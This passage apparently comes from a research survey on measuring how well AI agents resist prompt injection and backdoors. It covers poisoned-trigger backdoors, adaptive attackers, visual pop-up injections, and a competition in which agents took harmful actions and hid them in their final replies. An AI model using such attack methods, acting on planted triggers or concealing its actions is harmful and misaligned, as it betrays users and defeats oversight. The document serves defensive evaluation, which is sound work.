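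The published success rates also measure different things. Liao and colleagues measured how often injected text misled Operator, while the 95% that Wang and colleagues report for BadAgent comes from a model they altered themselves. A company could test its own agent with BadAgent only by poisoning a copy. Averaging the two kinds of rate would combine how easily an existing agent is misled with how well someone trained a backdoor into a new one.

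These objections seem to rule out a single score but not a shared set of labels. The record used for other attacks can also hold a backdoor's goal, trigger, place of insertion and harmful action. Evidence that a backdoor is absent has to be reported separately, because a clean test result means much less when the tester doesn't know which inputs to try.

### The chance of meeting an unknown trigger

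Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, and a red team runs 1,000 independent tests on inputs drawn at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The team would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger. Finding the backdoor also requires that it work and that the testers notice the harm. If it works 95% of the time and the testers recognise the harm in half of those cases, the chance of finding it in 1,000 tests falls to about 4.6%. In deployment, a company's agent handling 10,000 such inputs a day would meet the trigger about once a day.

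A trigger that requires two conditions can easily be this rare. If a phrase appears in one of 100 requests and a certain session state in one of 100 sessions, and the two are independent, they occur together once in 10,000. A team could test the phrase and the state separately and see nothing wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger occurs by chance. An attacker who uses a meaningless patch of noise can keep it off every screen except the victim's, so random testing will almost never find it. But some published triggers are quite common. SlowBA's pop-ups imitate notification requests and system update announcements, and AgentRAE's icons belong to apps such as TikTok and Discord. Attackers choose these to avoid suspicion, but ordinary notifications on a user's or tester's screen could then set off the backdoor by accident. Red teams can therefore fill their test screens with everyday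 pop-ups, notifications and update notices, and time the agent's responses.

### What a red team can conclude

If 1,000 random tests produce no harmful action, a team can be 95% confident that similar inputs cause detectable harm less than about 0.3% of the time. The model could still have a backdoor, because a trigger that appears in one of 10,000 inputs is well below that limit.

Even without the weights, a team that can run the surrounding software can find out what a backdoor could do by replacing the model with a script that behaves well for several steps and then tries to upload the accounts file. If the upload succeeds, the agent's safety depends entirely on the model being sound, whatever the trigger. This test covers backdoors nobody has thought of, but only for the harmful actions the team thinks to script.

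An auditor with access to the training data could search more directly. In Ye and colleagues' poisoned examples, the answer is always the position of the same kind of patch, so the auditor could look for answers that follow an odd feature of the screen instead of the instruction. This is harder when the trigger is an ordinary icon and the attacker's action is one that agents often take. Searching the data also doesn't help if the developer downloaded a model that someone else had already poisoned.

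A team that has the weights can compare the model with an earlier version, examine its internal activity or try to train the backdoor away. Such attempts have had mixed results so far. Clean fine-tuning reduced AgentGhost's success rate from 100% to 80.6% on one benchmark. Asking the agent to reflect on its actions reduced the rate at which the whole action matched what the attacker wanted to 22.1%, but the agent still chose the attacker's type of action 87.5% of the time. Clean fine-tuning reduced VisualTrap's success rate from 80% to 40% when only the language part of the model had been poisoned, but did little when the vision part had been. Luo and colleagues report that AgentRAE gets past eight defences. They argue that methods which check a fixed list of possible outputs suit agents poorly, because agents' actions can form open-ended sequences.

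An organisation with the weights could also test how well it can find backdoors. One team would plant backdoors with different kinds of triggers in some copies of the model, and another team would look for them without knowing the triggers or which copies were clean. If the second team found 18 of 20 planted backdoors and raised few false alarms, its failure to find one in the original model would be some evidence that the model had none. That evidence would be weaker if an attacker might have used methods the first team hadn't imagined.

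## Whether fixed tests or adaptive attackers should measure an agent

A red team's results also depend on how hard it searches. Claude Opus 4.8 fell for only 0.7% of the attacks in RedTeamCUA, nearly all of which use one template. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacked the same model on 50 of that suite's forum tasks, using a system that learns from each failure and writes a new text. The system succeeded on 24% of those tasks within ten attempts each.

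RedTeamCUA is a fixed test, because every agent faces the same texts. SIR is an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack based on how the target responds. Developers publish results from both kinds of test under the same name, attack success rate.

### The case for fixed attacks

A developer who runs the same attacks on two versions of an agent can compare the results attack by attack. Suppose the old version falls for 12 attacks that the new one resists, and the new version falls for 2 that the old one resists. If the versions were equally secure, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

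This comparison needs an environment that stays the same between runs. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes one built for Chrome's browsing agent. The agent visits an ordinary web address, but a proxy intercepts the request and serves a synthetic site. Every run starts from the same clean state. Google keeps the real addresses because an agent that detects a test may behave differently. Testers can still place an injection in text, images or tools at any point in a task, so a repeatable environment doesn't require fixed attacks.

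Fixed tests are also cheaper than adaptive attacks. Running RedTeamCUA's template once on the 50 tasks cost Xiong and colleagues about $250 with Opus 4.8. A full round of new attempts cost about the same, so ten rounds could cost about $2,500.

Fixed tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, which introduces an automated attacker of that name, reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Developers can also train on published attacks, on purpose or by accident, and a better score may then mean only that the model has learned the test.

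### Changing only the search

Each case in SIR consists of a user's task, an attacker's goal and one forum comment that the attacker may write. A language model writes the comment using a list of general principles. The agent does its task, and then a script checks the machine. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run. If the attack fails, a model reads the record of the run, works out what went wrong, and adds a principle to a library that all the cases share.

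| Agent | Fixed template, one attempt | Up to ten attempts, no feedback | Up to ten attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The goals and the delivery are the same in all three columns, so a red team can choose its search procedure separately from either. The search procedure is also separate from construction, because the labels in PIAtlas depend only on the finished text, though a search is partly a way of choosing a construction. Xiong and colleagues also froze the library and tested it on 50 new cases, with one attempt each and no further feedback. Compared with the original principles alone, the library raised success from 6% to 26% on Gemini and from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8. The search had already ended, so the gain came from what the attacker had learned about writing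 such texts.

The gap between the first two columns is harder to interpret because the template had fewer than ten attempts, and a text that fails once can work the next time. Xiong and colleagues argue that the extra attempts don't explain the gap, since repeating the template would only repeat the same text, but the template should still have had ten attempts. The last two columns have equal budgets, so they show more fairly what feedback adds, although each figure comes from only 50 cases. For Gemini, the 95% intervals are about 3% to 19% without feedback and 18% to 42% with it.

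Some goals remained harder than others even when attackers adapted. With feedback, attempts to steal data still succeeded only 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Gemini.

### A competition with a concealment rule

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a competition in which people searched for attacks that worked. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were calling tools, writing code or operating a screen. The competition had 41 scenarios, including four from a trial round that the main results leave out.

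The attackers had a lot of help. They could read the whole conversation up to the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could also try a text on the agent, read its response and revise the text before submitting it for judging.

To win, an attacker had to make the agent take the harmful action and then write a final reply that didn't reveal it. This requirement makes sense for computer use agents because most users read the last message, not the record of clicks. A script checked the action and a language model judged the reply, but seven of the 41 scenarios used only the script, so they couldn't check whether the reply hid the action.

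Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The highest rate was 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. A developer could therefore truthfully report that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts or in 35% of scenarios.

The concealment rule also affected the comparison. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only about 24% of the attempts in which it took it, which implies it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. Without the rule, Gemini's rate would have been about eight times that of Opus 4.5 instead of 17 times.

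Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Across all the rerun attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 2.5%, but most of them had first succeeded against weaker models. A fixed set gathered this way will make a strong model look nearly immune.

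Many of the attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against. Reruns worked more often on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the success rate was often not far above half.

### Defences tested on unfamiliar attacks

Adaptive attackers got past all 12 of the text defences that Nasr, Carlini and others tested, according to Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test in November on defences for agents that look at web pages.

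Their attack is a pop-up with an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again. Its button leads to the attacker's page or starts a download, and the address doesn't appear in the screenshot. They first tried fixed pop-ups. Then they told a language model how each defence worked and had it rewrite the notice and change the background, with at most ten attempts per page. They measured the selected page on three further runs, so the reported rate doesn't depend on one lucky run during the search.

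The table gives the share of runs in which an agent that sees only screenshots completed the attacker's action.

| Defence | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | |
| WARD-2B, a detector trained to recognise malicious pages | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which puts examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% |
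| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% |

Adaptive attacks on this agent succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across all ten defences. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, though, and adaptation made a large difference only to DeAction, ICD and SnapGuard. Several defences had cut attack success to nearly zero against the more explicit pop-ups of the older VPI-Bench, so for much of the field a new fixed test was enough to reveal weaknesses that the old one had missed.

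Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. Its failure rate on the fixed pages fell to zero, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Similarly, DeAction interrupted 5 of 60 harmless runs with this agent and 43 of 60 with another that also reads the page's structure.

These agents used a model with only 8 billion parameters and fell for nearly every attack when undefended. Stronger agents may behave differently, though training against attacks doesn't remove the gap between fixed and adaptive results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes hardened agents that fell for under 0.5% of off-the-shelf attacks but up to 10% of 40 difficult cases after about 250 rewrites.

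### Old techniques on new models

Published success rates can also go out of date. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (June 2026), Saban rewrote attack techniques by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers and tested them on simulated websites, in a study of 793 episodes. The original papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, but none of the 140 episodes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two newest models tested, ended in a successful attack.

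This is decent evidence that the old rates don't describe the new models, but weaker evidence that the new models are safe. Only 158 of the 793 episodes used the new models, and Saban excluded 18 of those because a bank balance had changed during the experiment and invalidated the check. No attack succeeded in the remaining 140, but the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

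Saban also tried an automated attacker, which had no success in 100 attempts either. It added random strings to existing injections and had five tries per combination. Its only feedback was whether an attack had worked, and since none had, it had no useful information for improving the next try. Five tries without useful feedback are a weak test of adaptation, and Saban accepts that a better trained attacker might succeed.

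The same two models did far worse as coding agents when Saban gave them skill files with harmful steps hidden inside. The best handwritten attack succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser. That could be so, but the attacks and the judging also differed between the two settings, and a skill file, unlike a web page, is supposed to give the agent instructions.

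Saban attributes the high rates in earlier work to reinforcement learning, which finds odd wordings that people wouldn't write and safety training doesn't cover. But in Xiong and colleagues' results, SIR's plain-language comments beat Opus 4.8 on 24% of tasks, even though the attacker wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. Fitting the text to the task and learning from refusals may therefore matter as much as odd wording.

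The study also audits six earlier papers. For four of them, the developer has since retired the target model and the researchers never released the attack texts, so nobody can repeat the measurements exactly. Saban marks RedTeamCUA as impossible to reproduce, which seems too harsh, since both the Qwen Team and Xiong and colleagues ran its attacks on newer models in 2026. Releasing the texts also carries a risk. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen, and none of these worked on a closed model. They gave the full collection to the two government institutes.

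### How many attempts the attacker gets

If attack attempts are independent and each succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An attacker who can keep trying will therefore probably succeed against an agent that resists 98% of attacks.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, so the average is still 2%. After 50 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable fifth, or about 20% of all scenarios instead of 64%. Differences in difficulty always make the result lower than the formula gives for the average rate. Learning raises it, since an attacker who studies each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. An attacker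 who keeps rewording one bad idea gains little from the extra attempts.

On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula for independent attempts gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The second figure is far too high, presumably because by then the attacker has used up the easy scenarios.

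### What developers report

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, now give many results by number of attempts. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections for an outside benchmark and for adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browsing. VentureBeat reports from the card that attacks on a desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

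The July card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. On the same test, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 20.0% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of what the agent will encounter, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

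An attack success rate doesn't always measure the chance that an attacker succeeds within its full budget of attempts. In one browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, but calculated the success rate as a share of the attacks the model encountered. With the newest safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be much higher.

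Results for this one model vary enormously from test to test.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Attempts that met the rules for success | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Attacks encountered, without and with the newest safeguards | 8.0% and 1.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
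| RedTeamCUA, 50 selected examples | Usable runs in which the attack succeeded | 83% |

The highest figure comes from a fixed test, but that test used the examples that had worked best on earlier agents. So fixed tests don't always make an agent look better than it is.

In an August update covered by TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, and on an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% shows resistance to an attacker the model had practised against. The 3.77% can't be compared with the 20.0% in Anthropic's card, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

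Other developers publish less. VentureBeat's comparison found published injection tests in four settings for Opus 4.8 and in one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.5 test used only known attacks. It found none for Google's Gemini 3 models.

### Comparing versions, resisting an attacker and estimating risk

A developer can check whether an update has made its agent worse by rerunning an old set of attacks. If an attack that failed on the old version succeeds on the new one, the developer has found a regression, even if the attacks are widely known. Rerunning them can't show whether the update has introduced new kinds of weaknesses. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra for both problems, though it tested jailbreaks instead of injections. It reran the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and then ran its latest automated attackers against the model.

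An adaptive test can support a claim about a particular attacker if the claim includes what the attacker knew, what feedback they had, how many attempts they made and what counted as success. A stranger who wants the spreadsheet user's accounts file may get only one chance, because the agent reads the thread once and the stranger sees nothing unless the file arrives. But the stranger can rehearse on their own copy of the agent as many times as they can, and post only the text that worked best. Rehearsing on a different agent may also work. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried pages adapted to one model on two others, the average success rates were 84% to 95%. A low success rate for first attempts is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who has rehearsed.

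Estimating the risk in use also requires knowing how often an agent meets an attack. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 outside pages a day, one page in 10,000 carries a rehearsed attack, and such attacks work 2% of the time. The company can expect a successful attack about every five days. If only one page in a million carries an attack, that falls to about one every 500 days. Neither a fixed set nor an adaptive attacker measures how often agents meet attacks, so the company would have to estimate this from its own logs. It would be most likely to miss the attacks that met the competition's concealment rule.

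## Whether to count successes or distinct kinds of failure

SIR, the adaptive attacker that learns from its failures, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 12 of 50 forum tasks. The success rate is 24% whether it found twelve ways to mislead the agent or one way that worked twelve times. The difference matters because the developer might fix a single weakness with one round of training but would need much more work to fix twelve.

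Some red teams therefore also report coverage. This can mean the share of a taxonomy's categories that a test tried, which describes only the test, or the share in which it found a working attack, which also depends on the agent. A team that tries all six construction classes in PIAtlas and finds no working attack has 100% coverage by the first definition and 0% by the second.

### How leaving out a class raises the score

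Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, explain why a good score can hide an untested weakness. Suppose an attacker tries as hard as possible but may use only one class of construction, c. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives this attacker. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a team tests, then

min of R_c over S ≥ min of R_c over C,

because the smallest number in part of a list can't be below the smallest in the whole list.

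Suppose an agent withstands 95% of test scenarios that use instruction manipulation, 90% that use social engineering, 88% that use output coercion, 85% that use scenario framing, 80% that use obfuscation and 40% that use structural spoofing. A team that leaves out structural spoofing will report that the agent withstands at least 80% of scenarios in every class, when the true minimum is 40%. If the team runs the same number of tests in each class, it will also report an average attack success rate of 12.4% instead of 20.3%.

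Even the 40% may be too generous, since a real attacker can switch classes. If one class of attack beats an agent in 10 of 100 scenarios and another beats it in a different 10, the agent survives 90% of the time against each class but only 80% against an attacker who tries both.

Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash as a real example. The model withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when Google restricted the attacker to inserting fake conversation turns, a form of structural spoofing. A restriction can't help an attacker that already searches perfectly, so if the budgets were the same, the unrestricted attacker must have used too few of its attempts on the technique that worked best.

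### What common benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis labelled public attack templates for PIAtlas and counted the classes in each benchmark, treating a class as present if at least 5% of the benchmark's templates used it. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents that call tools, each contain two of the six classes. AgentDojo and its relative AgentDyn contain four. None of these benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing, although developers often test defences on them.

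Some of those counts could also change easily because they are based on few templates. AgentDyn has only 11 distinct templates, so a single template is enough to add a class. Two collections of injections cover all six classes, but they have just 154 and 20 templates.

People attacking a live defence used a different mix of attack methods. In the sample from LLMail-Inject, the email competition, 76% of templates used structural spoofing, compared with 35% of the curated templates from benchmarks. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition templates and 5% of the benchmark templates, and social engineering in 67% and 29%. Scenario framing was rarer in the competition, at 4% compared with 14%.

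Part of this contrast comes from the make-up of the curated set. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the set's 4,663 templates, built by putting 400 tool names into a few wrappers, and none of the 2,000 uses social engineering or obfuscation. Without that benchmark, roughly 52% of curated templates would use social engineering, much closer to the competition's 67%. The other two gaps would remain, with spoofing in about 32% of curated templates and obfuscation in about 9%.

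The competition figures also describe what people tried. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their objective. Attackers may have turned to obfuscation because it worked or because other methods had failed. Either way, a developer who tests only on AgentDojo will learn little about how an agent responds to the attacks people attempt against a defended system.

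Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks list the classes they contain, include several different templates for each class, and add attacks that people wrote against a live defence.

### Sweeping the taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an automated attacker, to find many kinds of working attack. It takes a scenario from a benchmark and can begin with the benchmark's own template. A model called the generator then writes one short injected text for each of 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, all making the same request. If a text fails, another model reads the record of the run and identifies why, for example that the agent treated the text as data. The generator then writes up to three new versions with the same construction. The search allows up to 529 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success.

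Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques for which at least one injection anywhere in the benchmark succeeded against a given agent. Claude Opus 5.5 labels every attacker's successful texts without seeing the attacker's identity or intended technique.

They compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, using an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it had already collected against the same model. Climbing the Hill trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. AutoDojo uses a model to rewrite failed injections, but it doesn't run on AgentDojo's hardest suite, so the table omits it. The success rates are shares of scenarios, and each attacker could use no more compute than AutoPI's full search. That limit allowed 529 attempts per scenario by AutoPI, 41 by Climbing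 the Hill and 32 by PIMiner. The coverage figures come from a longer test, in which the other attackers had more attempts.

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
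| AutoPI, full sweep and refinement | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer who collected those successes would have 788 labelled examples, but only one would use scenario framing and none would use encoded text. AutoPI's two strategies show the same trade-off between the number and variety of successes. Rewriting a strong template succeeds more often than the other strategy, but nearly all the successful texts keep something from the template.

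Coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI's lead narrowed. It averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill.

The comparison is circular because AutoPI writes its attacks from the list that is later used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis checked this by using two text encoders, which do not use PIAtlas, to measure how far apart the texts were. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as AutoPI's with one encoder and more varied with the other. When Damianakis and Psounis removed the scenarios that the fixed template could already beat, AutoPI's attacks were more varied with both encoders. So AutoPI's extra variety is probably real, but smaller than a reader would infer from the figures of 31 and 22.

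AutoPI did less well on IPI Arena, the public release of the 41 scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. Eight of these are computer use scenarios, each starting from a conversation already under way. AutoPI succeeded in 14 of the 41 scenarios, PIMiner in 16 and Climbing the Hill in 15. In equal samples of eight successes, AutoPI averaged 8.8 distinct techniques and PIMiner 16.9. This is partly because each of PIMiner's texts had about five technique labels, while each of AutoPI's had fewer than two. A long text that combines five techniques is counted as using all five, even if only one of them persuaded the model. AutoPI's generator also refused some of the goals, and about a quarter of its attempts in the sweep produced no usable text.

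The abstract also reports that AutoPI had 20% to 50% higher success and 25% to 400% higher class coverage than the other attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5. These percentages rest on very few cases. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each succeeded in 5. Four of AutoPI's six successes, and three of the five classes it covered, came from the fixed template, so the other two classes came from two injections. The test shows more clearly that Haiku 5.5 resisted all four attackers in over 90% of scenarios.

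### Adding the consequence and the environment

If attacks are classified only by how the injected text is built, an upload and a deletion can count as the same kind of failure. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a unique vulnerability for each combination of consequence, injection method and environment (such as a mailbox or a calendar) with at least one successful test. In one case, the attacker's text was in the title of an empty chat channel, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace.

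ASPIRE first examines the agent's tools and draws a graph of possible paths from outside content to harmful actions. Two models then propose tests over eight rounds. One looks for new consequences and little-tested environments, while the other repeats and extends attacks that worked or nearly worked. A separate model writes the injected text and an ordinary user request to go with it. ASPIRE updates the graph with the result of each test.

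He and colleagues also ran each of the two models alone against agents built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The success rate here is the share of all tests that succeeded, not the share of scenarios.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had a higher success rate than the explore-only search, but it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The comparison is a little unfair to the exploit-only search, because it could only work on candidates from the initial examination of the tools. The last row also seems to combine a success rate for AgentDojo with a count over both AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

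Defences also change rank when distinct vulnerabilities are counted instead of successes. On AgentDojo, a detector called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON, which looks for actions that don't depend on the user's task, lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON left fewer unique vulnerabilities across the two benchmarks, 78 compared with PI-Guard's 84. That difference could easily be luck, so the more useful finding is that all six injection methods still worked at least once under every defence tested.

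ASPIRE chooses its own consequences and user requests, so it can pick easy goals. Its 52.4% rate therefore can't be compared with the rates below 1% that He and colleagues report for older attackers on fixed tasks.

A count of distinct kinds also gives no idea of how evenly the successes fall among them. For this, He and colleagues use normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K,

where K is the number of categories and p_k is the share of successes in category k. H is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if one category has everything. Suppose 96 successes use six methods, but 91 of them use the same one and each of the others appears once. All six methods count as covered, yet H is only 0.16. When Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attack, H for consequences was 0.90, and with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it fell to 0.59.

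### What narrow attacks do to training

Google DeepMind (2025) says it built an automated system to probe Gemini partly because finding these attacks by hand is slow. Developers then train new models on the attacks such systems find, so a system that finds only a few kinds of attack can leave gaps in the next model's defences.

OpenAI trains its automated attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which attacking and defending models learn against each other. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defender, and OpenAI now requires that its attacker not settle on a single style. They also report that Google rewards its attacker for finding new manipulation techniques, but not for new wordings.

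There is some direct evidence that narrow training does harm. In one experiment, adding generated attacks to a model's training data raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added attacks clustered around two templates. The rise is small, but more training against attacks should have lowered the rate. Damianakis and Psounis take these figures from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which concludes that successful attacks don't automatically make useful training data. Its training method therefore rewards the attacker for covering different strategies.

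In the same work, the defending model also learned to reason about whether an action serves the user's task, whatever the injected text looks like. Adding this reasoning to ordinary training on attacks cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of an adaptive attacker from 40.0% to 27.5%. If a model can learn a check that doesn't depend on how the attack is built, variety in the training attacks may matter less than Damianakis and Psounis suppose.

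According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. A team that measured coverage only by how attacks were constructed, and not by how they were delivered, could miss this gap, because the same construction might appear in both places.

Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks. They could train one model on 400 varied successful attacks and another on 400 repetitive ones, then compare how well the two resist attacks that neither has seen.

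### Objections to counting kinds

A count of distinct kinds of failure depends on which kinds are listed and how finely they are divided. AutoPI found working attacks for 31 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, or 91%. If a later version of PIAtlas added six techniques and the same attacks used none of them, coverage would drop to 78% with no change in the agent or the attacker. Someone who divided environments more finely than He and colleagues would count more unique vulnerabilities in the same test runs. Their paper reports 27 environments reached in one tally and 40 in another.

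Damianakis and Psounis accept that a different taxonomy would give different values, but argue that a published one lets people compare attackers by the same standard, whereas each earlier group measured variety over its own private set of strategies. They add that an attacker can inflate measures of textual difference by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words, neither of which raises a score based on a taxonomy. Success rates similarly depend on which scenarios someone chooses. A team can limit the effect of its choice of taxonomy by naming the version it used and never comparing percentages across versions.

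Coverage also gives trivial and disastrous failures the same weight. An agent that subscribes to a stranger's newsletter in five different ways would score worse than one that publishes its user's login keys in one way. Even ASPIRE, which records the consequence, adds one to the total for each combination. It is sensible to report severe goals separately, so that results on minor goals can't offset a leaked key. Someone would then have to rank the harms, and the ranking for a bank would differ from the ranking for a school.

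The objection about chance is harder to dismiss. Suppose a technique works on only one attempt in a thousand. A team that tries it once in each of 946 scenarios, the number in AutoPI's main run, has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once and therefore counting the technique as covered. With a benchmark of 41 scenarios, the chance is 4%. Larger tests will therefore show higher coverage of the same agent.

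In AutoPI's main test, the agent's model always chose its most probable next token, so rerunning the same text should give much the same result. Chance affects the result mostly through the wording and the scenario. Haiku 5.5 ran with its normal settings, which involve random sampling, so an attack that succeeded once might well fail on a rerun. Even a rare success counts as a failure of the agent, because the agent carried out the attacker's request. But a developer deciding what to fix needs to know whether an attack works once in a thousand attempts or six times in ten, which requires running each successful text again.

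### A test plan for the spreadsheet user

Suppose a red team tests the spreadsheet user's agent with three goals: sending out the accounts file, deleting it, and filling the disk so that the user can't save the spreadsheet. It delivers the attacks in four ways: a forum reply, an email, a chat message and words inside an image. It also uses the six construction classes from PIAtlas. A plain command represents instruction manipulation, and each of the other five classes adds one construction to that command. This makes 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 combinations, or 720 trials if each is tested ten times.

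Suppose the agent's only real weakness is that it trusts text in an image when the text imitates a system notice. Attacks that exploit this succeed in six of ten trials requesting the upload and six of ten requesting the deletion. They fail when they request filling the disk, because that takes too many steps, and no other attack works. The team has 12 successes in 720 trials and can describe them in several ways.

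| What the team reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all trials | 12 of 720 | 1.7% |
| Success rate for images | 12 of 180 | 6.7% |
| Success rate for structural spoofing | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Success rate for spoofing in images | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Success rate without images | 0 of 540 | 0% |
| Cells with a working attack | 2 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Constructions with a working attack | 1 of 6 | 17% |
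| Goals with a working attack | 2 of 3 | 67% |

A company that releases agents when fewer than 2% of attacks succeed would release this one, even though an attacker who knew about the weakness could steal the accounts file 60% of the time. The share of cells with a successful attack, 2.8%, looks just as reassuring as the overall rate, so the team should publish the whole grid and not only one or both totals.

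Ten trials are enough to find a cell like these, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all ten only about once in 10,000 tries. They are a weak test of the other 70 cells, because an attack that works 10% of the time would still fail all ten trials in 35% of cases. Zero successes in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the team would need 59 trials in every cell, or 4,248 in total. It could instead run the 720 trials first, then run more on the severe goals and on the cells next to any success.

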